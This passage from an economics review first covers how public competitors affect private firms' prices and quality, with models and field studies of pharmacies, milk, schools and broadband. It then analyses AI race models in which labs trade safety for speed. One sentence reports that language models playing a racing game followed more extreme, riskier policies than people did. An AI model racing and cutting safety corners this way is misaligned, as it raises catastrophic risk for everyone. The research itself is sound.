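Kuo and colleagues add a tax or subsidy on quality. A tax of 0.50 per unit of quality achieves the best outcome if the first firm is fully public, and a subsidy of about 0.17 does so if it is fully private. No single rate works if the first firm is partly privatized, because the two firms then charge different prices whenever their qualities differ. White's result that ownership doesn't matter under the best subsidy therefore doesn't hold in this model.

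### When the government fixes the price

Hospitals and schools often can't set their prices, so they compete for patients or pupils on quality alone. Suppose two providers are at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and the regulated price leaves each a margin of 1.2 per buyer. Travel costs buyers 2 per unit of distance, and providing quality q costs a provider q²/2.

If a private provider raises its quality slightly, its market share rises by a quarter of the increase (1 divided by twice the travel cost). Each extra buyer brings in 1.2, so the provider gains 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.30, per unit of quality. The marginal cost of quality equals q, so the provider chooses a quality of 0.30 regardless of its rival's quality.

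A public provider that maximizes welfare counts what its buyers gain from better quality. Those who switch to it are indifferent between the two providers, so the social gain from a little more quality is just its share of buyers. It therefore chooses

q = 0.5 + (q − 0.30)/4

which gives 0.57.

| Providers | First provider's quality | Second provider's quality | Welfare gain from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
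| Both private | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| First public, second private | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.237 |
| Best for society | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The public provider recovers two-thirds of the welfare lost when both providers are private, entirely through its own higher quality. Its quality exceeds 0.50 because more than half of buyers choose it over the low-quality private provider. Most buyers who live near the private provider still use it and gain nothing from the public provider's higher quality.

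A higher price would help them. At a margin of 2, private and public providers both choose a quality of 0.50, so ownership no longer matters. Alternatively, the government could leave the margin at 1.2 and pay 0.20 per unit of quality. Kuo and colleagues show that with a regulated price, the best quality subsidy works equally well for any welfare weight. Poyago-Theotoky reports a related result from Ghandour and Straume (2020). In their model of one public and two private hospitals, a higher regulated price lowers the public hospital's quality and raises that of at least one private hospital. In the numerical example, raising the margin from 1.2 to 2 lowers public quality from 0.57 to 0.50.

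However, one price can't suit two providers with different aims. In Herr (2011), *Quality and Welfare in a Mixed Duopoly with Regulated Prices*, the public hospital values its number of patients as well as its profit, and privatizing it may raise welfare. If the public hospital in the example values each patient at 1 on top of the margin, it always chooses 0.25 more quality than the private hospital. The regulator's best margin is then 1.5, which gives qualities of 0.625 at the public hospital and 0.375 at the private one. After privatization, a margin of 2 gives 0.50 at both. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Herr's case for privatization applies when the hospitals are about equally efficient and competition is weak, but a more efficient public hospital facing strong competition may be worth keeping public.

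Private providers may also care about their patients. Brekke, Siciliani and Straume (2011) assume that all hospitals do so to some degree, and find that more competition can raise or lower quality. Suppose that two identical hospitals each value their patients' gain from quality 80% as much as the patients do, and that a lump-sum grant covers each hospital's loss of 0.5 per patient. If the travel cost falls from 2 to 1, so that patients switch more readily, quality falls from 0.34 to 0.25, because good care now attracts more patients and the hospital loses money on each one. If the hospitals instead earned a margin of 1.2 per patient, the same change would raise quality. A government that wants competition to improve hospitals therefore has to pay them enough for each patient.

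In *Quality Competition in Regulated Markets*, Ghandour assumes that only the public provider cares in this way. More competition can still raise or lower the public provider's quality, and it may also lower the private provider's.

*Location Choice and Quality Competition in Mixed Hospital Markets* (Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe, 2017) finds that letting a private hospital into a public market typically raises quality, but that the entrant locates toward the edge of the market to avoid expensive competition on quality. Whether welfare rises depends on the regulator's budget and on how much the public hospital cares about its patients.

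### When public quality raises private quality

In the regulated example, the private provider doesn't respond to changes in its rival's quality because an improvement always wins the same number of buyers and each buyer always brings in the same margin. It will respond if its margin rises as it loses buyers. Suppose each extra patient at a crowded private hospital costs more to treat than the last. The hospital's margin is 1.2 when it has half of the patients and rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of the market it loses. If the public hospital raises its quality from 0.30 to 0.57, the private hospital has room for more patients and earns more from each one it attracts, so it raises its own quality from 0.30 to 0.33.

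A private hospital that cares about its patients has a reason to do the opposite, since any improvement now benefits fewer people.

When firms set their own prices, the private firm's response to a public firm's quality improvement depends on buyers' tastes and on the cost of quality. In Laine and Ma's example, where buyers' valuations of quality range from 10 to 11, the private firm raises its quality by 0.1 for every 0.3 that the public firm adds. The public firm's improvement leaves the private firm with buyers who value quality more on average, regardless of which firm makes the better product. In the numerical version of Ishibashi and Kaneko's model, the private firm instead cuts its quality by 0.1 for every 0.3 that the public firm adds. Its buyers all value quality equally, so losing some of them only reduces the sales over which it can recover the fixed cost of quality.

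These models assume that the private provider already maximizes its profit. But a lax provider might improve when a good public rival opens nearby, and economists have tested this in field studies of schools.

All these responses also require buyers to notice quality. In the next table, which uses the regulated example again, buyers see only part of any difference between the two providers.

| Share of the difference that buyers notice | Private quality | Public quality | Welfare gain, two private providers | Welfare gain, one public provider |
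|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.210 | 0.237 |
| Half | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.128 | 0.203 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.125 |

A private provider spends on quality only to attract buyers, so it cuts back when they can't see the result. The public provider hardly changes, because its buyers benefit from good care whether or not they could have recognized it in advance. The case for a public provider is therefore strongest where quality is hardest to judge, provided that the government itself can make sure the quality is there. (The customers of AI labs may have similar trouble judging how safe a model is, if they would pay for safety at all.)

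Better information raises private quality directly. If buyers who had noticed half of the difference in quality began to notice all of it, private quality would double from 0.15 to 0.30, whereas improving the public provider would not change it. A public provider could presumably help by publishing results that made its rivals easier to judge, but none of these models includes that.

Where buyers can't inspect quality, they may rely on reputation. In *Does Competition Improve Service Quality?*, Lu, Serfes and colleagues (2017) studied American nursing homes and found that quality rises steadily with competition in homes that mostly serve publicly funded residents at regulated prices. In homes that serve both publicly funded and privately paying residents, quality first falls as competition increases, then rises. They attribute the results to two opposing effects of competition, one of which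 is a reason to build a reputation. The steady rise fits the regulated example, where a lower travel cost raises private quality as long as the margin is positive. But the study compares homes by who pays for the residents, not by who owns the home, so it doesn't test how a public competitor would affect quality.

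## Field evidence on how private firms respond to public ones, 2002 to 2026

To measure how a public competitor affects private firms, economists have to work out what those firms would have done without it. Comparing places with and without a public competitor can be misleading. In Chile, for example, private pharmacies already charged about 7% more in the counties that later opened a public pharmacy than in other counties. Someone who compared the two groups afterwards might wrongly attribute this earlier difference to the public pharmacies.

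The better studies rely on timing or chance. If some places get a public competitor earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the market, researchers can use the places still waiting to estimate what would have happened without one.

### Cheap medicine in Chile

Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, studied a pharmacy market where three private chains had about 80% of sales and had been involved in a collusion scandal in 2008. A mayor opened the first public pharmacy in October 2015, and by the end of 2018, 146 of the country's 344 counties had one.

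Public pharmacies charge about a third of what private ones do, partly because most of them buy through a public agency that also supplies hospitals and can negotiate lower prices. But they are less convenient. Each county has only one, so the average resident has 20 private pharmacies closer to home. They also have longer waits, shorter opening hours and an average of 2.2 versions of each drug, compared with 15.2 at private pharmacies.

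Mayors opened many of the public pharmacies just before the 2016 local elections, so the timing wasn't random. But among the counties that opened one, the order of opening had little to do with the local medicine market, and slow permits seem to have delayed some openings. Prices and sales at private pharmacies also showed no unusual trend beforehand.

Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the area were selling 3.8% less and charging 1.0% more. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2.4% to 5.2% for the fall in sales and from 0.6% to 1.4% for the rise in prices.

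Customers who switched saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed paid about $2 more. Few switched, so most customers lost slightly, but the average saving was still $3.40 a year, or 1.6% of spending on medicine. It would have been 62% larger if private pharmacies hadn't raised their prices.

Atal and colleagues calculate that these savings exceed the cost of the public pharmacies by 8.6%. That margin is uncertain because they estimate the cost from changes in county spending and revenue that are not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that people buy the same amount of medicine as before. If so, a lower price only moves money from sellers to buyers, which doesn't change welfare as most of the models measure it. The effect on welfare then depends on whether public pharmacies use more resources to supply the same medicine, and on how much their customers mind the inconvenience.

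Mayors may also have gained politically. In an experiment in Santiago, shoppers who received a flyer about the public pharmacy were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the incumbent, though the result is only marginally significant. A policy that costs most people $2 a year could still be popular if they don't notice the cost.

### Cheap milk in Mexico

In *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (2023), Jiménez-Hernández and Seira studied milk that the Mexican government sells through special stores. It also costs about a third of the private price, but they found that private prices fell. Two private companies, LALA and Alpura, account for 58% of all milk sales. Consumers regard the government milk as worse than private brands, and they may have to line up early in the morning to buy it.

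In 2013 and 2014, the government opened hundreds of new stores as part of a campaign against hunger. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira divided the country into hexagons and followed purchases in each one before and after a store opened. A year after an opening, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. Within two years, the average price they paid for private milk had fallen by 2.3%. Prices of soda, yogurt and cereal didn't change, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. The number of private producers didn't change either.

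They also compared households in the same municipality and month that lived at different distances from a store. Households 5.8 kilometers closer paid about 3% less for private milk, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 5%. But the difference is only about a quarter as large when comparing similar types of milk, so much of it seems to come from which milk people bought. The same could be true of part of the 2.3% fall, since that figure is also an average of what households paid.

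In August 2013, the government raised the price of its milk by 33 centavos after inflation, and private brands went up by 34 centavos at almost the same time. This looks like strong evidence that private sellers follow the government's price, but the private increase may be too large to be only a response to it. In the earlier numerical example of price competition, a private firm changes its price by only about a quarter as much as the public firm does. The government's increase also applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected region for comparison.

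Jiménez-Hernández and Seira estimated what would happen if the government closed its stores and gave eligible households the money instead. For every 68 centavos the program costs, households get a benefit worth 56 centavos from the government milk and another 20 from lower private prices. Without the effect on private prices, households would be better off with cash. Poorer households gain more than average from the program, and richer ones would prefer the cash.

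Vouchers for private milk would be even worse for the average household, because sellers would raise prices by 26 centavos for every peso of voucher. But the program's advantage over cash for households comes out of private producers' profits, so it is a much weaker argument for the program if those profits count as much as households' gains.

### Why private prices moved in opposite directions

The public product was cheap and of lower quality in both countries, so neither trait by itself can explain why private prices rose in one country and fell in the other. Atal and colleagues explain the Chilean result with a 2008 theory by Chen and Riordan, in which the effect on prices depends on which customers leave the private firms.

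As a hypothetical example, suppose a private pharmacy has 100 customers and pays nothing for its medicine. Half of the customers would pay up to 10 and the other half up to 6. The pharmacy earns 600 by charging 6 and serving everyone, but only 500 by charging 10, so it charges 6. A public pharmacy then opens and charges 2.

If every customer values the public pharmacy's service at 3 less than the private one's, the private pharmacy has to cut its price from 6 to 5 to keep them. If they all value it at 5 less, the private price stays at 6. A larger uniform quality gap therefore weakens the public pharmacy's effect but doesn't push the private price above 6.

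Now suppose that the customers who would pay 10 refuse to use the public pharmacy, while those who would pay 6 value it at only 1 less than the private one. To keep everyone, the private pharmacy would have to charge 3, which would earn 300. It earns more by charging 10 and losing half of its customers. The public pharmacy charges 2 in every case, but here the private price rises from 6 to 10.

A profit-maximizing seller's margin equals its sales divided by the number of sales it would lose by raising its price by one unit. Losing customers reduces both numbers. If entry takes away a tenth of a firm's sales but a fifth of the sales it would lose by raising its price, its margin rises by an eighth.

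Customers in Mexico probably sorted themselves less sharply. In January 2010, about 15% of the richest group of households bought government milk, not far below the 18% of all households. Only about half of the households that bought government milk in a given month bought no private milk, so private sellers still had a reason to compete for the others. (This comparison between the countries is an inference, since neither study tests it.)

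The evidence within Chile is mixed. Where the public pharmacy offered a wider range of drugs relative to private ones, private pharmacies lost more sales and raised prices more (1.3%, compared with 0.7% elsewhere), as would be expected if more of their price-sensitive customers had left. (These figures come from the paper's table; the price comparison is reversed in its text.) But private pharmacies close to a public one raised prices less than those farther away, even though they also lost more sales.

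The two studies also measure prices differently. The Chilean index follows a fixed set of drugs, while the main Mexican figure can fall when households buy cheaper brands, so the true difference may be smaller than it looks.

Prices can also rise in this way when the new competitor is private. Atal and colleagues cite evidence that makers of brand-name drugs raise their prices when cheaper generics appear. They also cite a 2002 study by Ward and colleagues, which found that the prices of some brand-name packaged goods rose when supermarkets introduced their own brands. Most earlier studies of public competition found that private prices fell, so Chile is an exception.

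### Better public schools

Governments often improve an existing public competitor instead of creating a new one. In Pakistan, a program gave grants to public schools in randomly chosen villages that had several public and private schools. Andrabi, Bau and colleagues (2024), in *Crowding in Private Quality*, found that after four years, test scores in the public schools were 0.2 standard deviations higher than in villages without the program. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

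Scores in private schools, which received no grants, rose by the same amount. Andrabi and colleagues report that private schools improved more when their market power was under greater threat. In a 2021 draft, they reported larger improvements in private schools that were closer to public schools or in villages with better public schools. They calculate that including the private pupils' gains makes the program 85% more cost-effective.

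Because the program chose villages at random, this is the clearest evidence here that a public competitor can lead private providers to improve their quality. The response is also surprisingly large, since private providers in the earlier numerical examples of quality competition improved by at most about a third as much as the public one. Those examples leave out lax providers, and some Pakistani private schools may have been neglecting easy improvements.

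In Peru, public investment in education rose in the 2010s and learning in public schools improved substantially. Fagernäs, de la Fuente Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Public Gains, Private Strains*, compared how urban private schools changed in places where public quality improved by different amounts. They found that better public schools reduced enrollment and test scores in private schools, mainly in areas with lower levels of education.

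This could mean that private schools got worse, as a private firm does in Ishibashi and Kaneko's model when it loses customers. But average scores would also fall if the strongest pupils moved to public schools, even if the private schools taught as well as before. The Peruvian study lacks the random selection used in Pakistan, so its results may also reflect other local changes.

### When private schools close

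The Dominican Republic tried to increase the number of public classrooms by 78% in five years. Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero studied the expansion in *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* and found that many private schools closed, while the survivors cut fees and improved quality. A companion version, *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision*, uses variation from a lottery in the procurement of the new schools and finds that test scores rose in both public and private schools.

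Families who used the surviving schools gained from lower fees and better teaching. The owners of the closed schools lost, and so did any pupils who had preferred those schools. A government that judged the program only by the surviving schools would miss these losses.

Giving an existing public school more money can drive out nearby private schools. *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies*, by Dinerstein and Smith, studied a New York City reform that increased funding for some public schools. An early version of the paper estimated that an extra $1,000 per pupil at a public school raised the chance that a small private school next to it would close within six years by 4.8 percentage points, from a base of 16%. Private school closures and fewer openings accounted for 32% of the total increase in public enrollment.

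The reform improved the public schools that received the money. But some pupils who left private schools may have ended up in worse schools, possibly undoing much of the gain in achievement. Better quality at every surviving public school therefore doesn't show that pupils learned more overall.

### City internet networks in the United States

A private internet company that expects a city to build its own network may decide not to invest, or it may build early to persuade the city to stay out. Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*, estimated which effect is larger. He combined estimates of household demand for broadband with a model of how public and private providers decide to enter and invest, then simulated a ban on public entry.

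Wilson found that cities crowd out more private investment in fiber-optic networks than they encourage. Banning city networks would still reduce welfare by $4 billion over ten years by this measure, because consumer surplus and city profits would fall by a combined $27 billion while private profits would rise by $23 billion.

The $4 billion is a small difference between two large estimates, and it would disappear if the ban's cost to consumers and cities were 15% lower. The result also depends on how the model represents companies' investment decisions, because Wilson simulated the ban instead of observing one.

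North Carolina has limited municipal broadband. In Pomona College's *Q&A*, Wilson describes how the city of Wilson had to stop serving neighboring cities after a federal court sided with the state in a dispute over those limits. The city could still offer the service within its own boundaries.

### How the findings compare with the models

| Private response | Where | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
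| Lower prices | Mexican milk; surviving Dominican private schools | Price competition in which private firms follow a low public price |
| Higher prices | Chilean medicine | Chen and Riordan's model, where the most price-sensitive customers leave |
| Better quality | Pakistani private schools; surviving Dominican private schools | Quality competition in which a private firm improves when its public rival does |
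| Lower test scores | Peruvian private schools | Ishibashi and Kaneko's model, if the schools themselves got worse |
| Closure or less investment | Dominican and New York private schools; American fiber networks | Free entry and exit for schools; quantity competition for fiber |

Chile's price increase is the hardest to reconcile with the mixed oligopoly models. In the standard quantity model, all firms sell the same good at the same price, so private firms can't raise their prices while the public firm undercuts them. In Haraguchi and Matsumura's price model, private firms respond to a low public price by lowering their own. Neither model includes customers who differ sharply in how much they like the public product.

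The Dominican result only partly fits the models of free entry. The models correctly predict that some private schools will close. They also predict that the survivors' price will eventually return to the break-even level, but survivors in the Dominican Republic charged less than before. Some may have been making excess profits earlier, or the market may still have been adjusting.

Private internet companies that build early to keep a city out of the market resemble the private leader in the quantity model, which expands output to make the public firm cut back. Once a city has built a network, a private company has fewer customers left to win, so it may invest less.

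### The missing evidence on research

None of these studies measures how much research private firms do. Atal and colleagues note that public pharmacies could reduce the incentive to develop drugs, but they expect the effect to be small because Chile provides only a small share of revenue for the companies that do the research. That argument wouldn't apply to a government whose purchases made up much of an industry's revenue.

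Wilson's study of fiber comes closest, but it covers investment in a technology that already exists. Customers still get a network if a city's replaces a private one, whereas a discovery may come later or not at all if a public laboratory discourages a private one from pursuing it.

Economists also cannot infer the effect on research from price changes. In the model by Gil Moltó and colleagues, a public firm lowers the price whether spillovers are absent or complete, but its private rival does less research when they are absent and slightly more when they are complete.

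The genome race offers no comparison group because it had only one public project and one main private rival. A better test would compare many research fields, some of which gained a public laboratory earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. It would track private research spending as well as discoveries, since a private laboratory could spend less and still discover more by building on public results. It would also need to last longer than the 18 months of the main Chilean estimates, because research can take years to respond.

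## A safety-motivated AI lab in the race models, 2016 to 2026

Since the field studies don't measure research, most of what economists can say about a cautious AI lab comes from theory. In the AI race models, unlike the patent race models, the winner's haste can cause a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) describes an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success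 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

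up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they dislike each other more, when there are more of them, and when capability matters less compared with taking risks. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
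| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. More teams usually add to the risk, with one exception. If enmity is 0.5, μ is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

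Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to firms that promise to give away winnings.

None of these teams is a safety-motivated lab. The nearest equivalent is a team with no enmity, which doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works. Even that team would rather win than lose to a careless rival, because its own AI is more likely to work. (This is an inference, since the model gives every team the same enmity.)

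### When the harm falls on everyone

In the models of output, private firms produce too little because they ignore part of what buyers gain. An AI lab in a hurry also ignores most of the harm it might do, so it may produce too much. A safety-motivated lab would then have to improve the market by holding back, rather than by expanding as a public firm does.

Choi and colleagues show that the two distortions can cancel out. In their model, a firm without rivals releases its AI at the right time if two ratios are equal: the harm it doesn't pay for relative to its liability, and the benefit it doesn't capture relative to its profit. For example, suppose a safe system earns the firm 10 and is worth another 40 to consumers, while an unsafe one does harm of 100, of which the firm pays 20. Both ratios are 4. The firm gains from a release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below a third, and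 so does society. If consumers gained only 10, the firm's limit would still be a third, but society's would be a sixth. (These numbers are made up, and they leave out what a release would reveal about safety.)

A firm could pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe much larger than itself, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Customers don't solve the problem, because someone who switches to a safer lab still faces the risk from all the others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) therefore treats underinvestment in safety as a collective action problem between companies.

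Delbono and Denicolò's public lab is satisfied with a discovery no matter who makes it, but a safety-motivated lab may consider a careless rival's win the worst possible result. If so, it has its own reason to race, as the public genome project may have had.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing. Every player suffers the same loss, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. This presumably holds only if a player can't reduce the risk much by waiting. If one lab's caution makes a catastrophe less likely, the size of the loss does affect that lab's decision.

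### Speed or safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety instead lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

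There is also a critical number of firms below which achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for them. Above it, they race even though they would expect to be better off if nobody achieved AGI. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

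Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

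If one firm convincingly commits to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita thinks similar reasoning could explain why racing firms call for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure to keep pace. A government-sponsored project that puts safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful. But it would add a competitor, and in the model more competitors mean more risk. That may be why the paper claims only that cautious public entry helps in some environments.

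Economists disagree about whether one lab's restraint spreads to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that one lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because every other lab still gains as much from speeding up, but that a common rule on research would slow it considerably. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the dangerous takeoff period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule.

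### Joining a race or replacing a racer

A small example, built for this reference, separates two things that a safety-motivated lab might do: join a race, or take the place of a lab that would otherwise be in it. Each lab picks a speed s between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is its share of the labs' total speed, and if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability s. A profit lab values only a safe win, so it maximizes

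(s / total speed) × (1 − s)

If there are n profit-maximizing labs, each chooses a speed of (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Whichever lab wins has that speed, so this is also the risk of catastrophe. The risk is 33% with two labs and 40% with three.

The safety-motivated lab minimizes the total risk, which is

(sum of squared speeds) / (sum of speeds)

All the labs choose their speeds simultaneously. If the safety-motivated lab speeds up, it is more likely to win in place of a more dangerous rival, but its own system becomes more dangerous. It does best with a speed equal to half the total risk.

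| Profit labs at the start | Risk at the start | Risk if a safety-motivated lab joins them | Risk if it replaces one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.4% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 38.6% | 33.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 41.3% | 38.6% |

Replacing one of two profit-maximizing labs with a safety-motivated one cuts the risk from 33% to 19%. The safety-motivated lab chooses a speed of 0.09 and wins only 29% of the time, but its rival slows from 0.33 to 0.23. If the rival hadn't slowed down, the risk would have fallen only to 28%, so most of the reduction comes from the rival's slowing down.

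A safety-motivated lab doesn't reduce the risk by joining a race between two profit-maximizing labs. The two labs respond to a third competitor by speeding up from 0.33 to 0.37, which cancels out the newcomer's caution. If the newcomer can commit in advance to a speed near 0.08, about half of what it would otherwise choose, the others speed up slightly less and the risk is 32.7%. That is lower than if it had stayed out, but the difference is too small to be much of a reason to found a company.

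Founders of cautious labs sometimes argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. In this example, that isn't enough to justify joining the race. The argument is much stronger if the new lab takes the place of a careless one, for instance by hiring the researchers or winning the funding the careless lab would have needed. This is hard for an observer to check, because the lab that would have existed never appears.

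The example can also produce a critical number of labs like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Suppose a catastrophe, whoever causes it, costs every lab as much as a safe win is worth. Two profit labs then choose a speed of 0.20 and expect to gain from the race. Three choose 0.25 and expect to break even. Four choose 0.27, and each expects to lose 0.09. All four still race, because a lab that dropped out could no longer win and would expect to lose 0.25 while the other three kept racing. Each would prefer that nobody raced.

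Profit-maximizing labs move more slowly if they care about the catastrophe, but the comparison doesn't change. A safety-motivated lab that replaces one of two profit-maximizing labs still halves the risk, from 20% to 10%, while one that joins the two still leaves it at 20%.

### What the example leaves out

Labs in the example lose nothing by delaying, so a profit lab with no rivals would go as slowly as it could and cause almost no risk. Closing one of two labs would therefore be even better than replacing it. In reality, people could die because of a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people already alive, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A lab that accepted this argument wouldn't try to minimize the risk.

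All the labs in the model are also equally able. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can achieve any level of safety, because that lab can then both win and be careful. But a moderate advantage can raise the risk. If one safety-motivated lab faces one profit lab, and each unit of the safety-motivated lab's speed counts three times as much in the race, the profit lab speeds up from 0.23 to 0.33 to keep a chance of winning, and the risk rises from 19% to 22%. The risk returns to 19% only when the advantage reaches about 11 to 1.

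Sharing safety research may reduce risk less than expected, because labs can respond by going faster. If a lab publishes a technique that halves the risk at any given speed, the two profit labs in the example double their speed from 0.33 to 0.67, and the risk stays at 33%. Better techniques reduce the risk only once the labs are going as fast as they can. For instance, a technique that cut the risk at any given speed by three-quarters would lower the overall risk to 25%.

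In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can get ahead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

The models' most damaging omission is the harm that a losing lab's system could do. If every lab eventually releases a system that could cause a catastrophe, the safety-motivated lab can't protect anyone by winning, because its rivals still release their systems and its own only adds to the risk.

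Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyzes a version of this problem in which the least restricted system determines the risk for everyone. A lab that is more careful than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the labs therefore end up as reckless as the lab most eager to win chooses to be, even if some care much less about winning. Replacing a profit-maximizing lab with a cautious one doesn't change the risk if the cautious lab cares at all about winning and another lab is as eager to win as the one replaced.

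But another competitor can make Polborn's race safer, because each lab then has less to gain from a little more recklessness. Suppose every lab thinks that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and that a lab whose system is 10% less restricted than its only rival's wins 95% of the time. By Polborn's formula, the risk of catastrophe is 42% with two labs, 39% with three and 21% with ten. If the same lead gave only a 57% chance of winning, the risk with two labs would be 7%. (These are the best outcomes the model allows. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium as well.)

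The incentive to race also depends on whether the labs' risks add up. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares both cases for labs that might let an AI improve itself. Suppose a lab gains 1 by going ahead but causes expected damage of 1.5 to both itself and its only rival. If the damage adds up, neither lab goes ahead, whatever the other does. If two labs that go ahead do no more damage than one, each goes ahead only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. In this second case, a safety-motivated lab could prevent a race simply because its rival expects it not to go ahead.

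Profit maximizers might also slow down on their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms whose risk of disaster grows as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. They can pause together while the gap is small and race once it is large. If the hazard is low enough, though, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a permanent joint pace. A safety-motivated lab would presumably matter more in that case, although each step of the race is then less dangerous.

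### When customers pay for safety

Many failures of AI systems hurt the customers who use them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is often hard to separate from work on product quality, so fierce competition should lead labs to prevent many kinds of accidents. It argues that labs still neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

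To include customers who avoid risky systems, suppose a lab's chance of winning depends on s(1 − s) instead of s, so that it loses customers in proportion to its risk. Two profit labs then slow from 0.33 to 0.25, and three slow from 0.40 to 0.29. With two labs, this is a smaller improvement than replacing one of them with a safety-motivated lab, but with three it is larger.

Customers have little reason to behave like this over a catastrophe that would affect them whichever lab they used. The result could still hold if the faults that annoy customers were also the ones that cause catastrophes. But if a lab could fix the visible faults without fixing the dangerous ones, it would keep its customers without becoming any safer, like the providers in the earlier quality example who cut back on whatever buyers couldn't see.

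### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants online, asked each to run a company, and analyzed 338 of them. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

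The study's planned hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers' clearest other finding was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

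The payoffs help to explain this. In the 60% version, if each player sticks to one choice throughout an average race, a player does best by matching the opponent. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player earns 59 points by choosing Safe and can expect about 49 by choosing Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, Safe earns about 5 points and Unsafe about 27.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant, and only when controlling for the player's first-round choice. But when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients imply that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

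*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models in place of people, extended it to more than two companies, and found that the models followed more extreme policies.

If AI executives behaved like these participants, one lab's restraint would spread to its rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect and Gan doesn't. But a short online game is weak evidence for that. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the patterns they found are associations, not causal effects. A setback in their game also hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared harm that distinguishes an AI race from an ordinary one.

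### Which earlier results carry over

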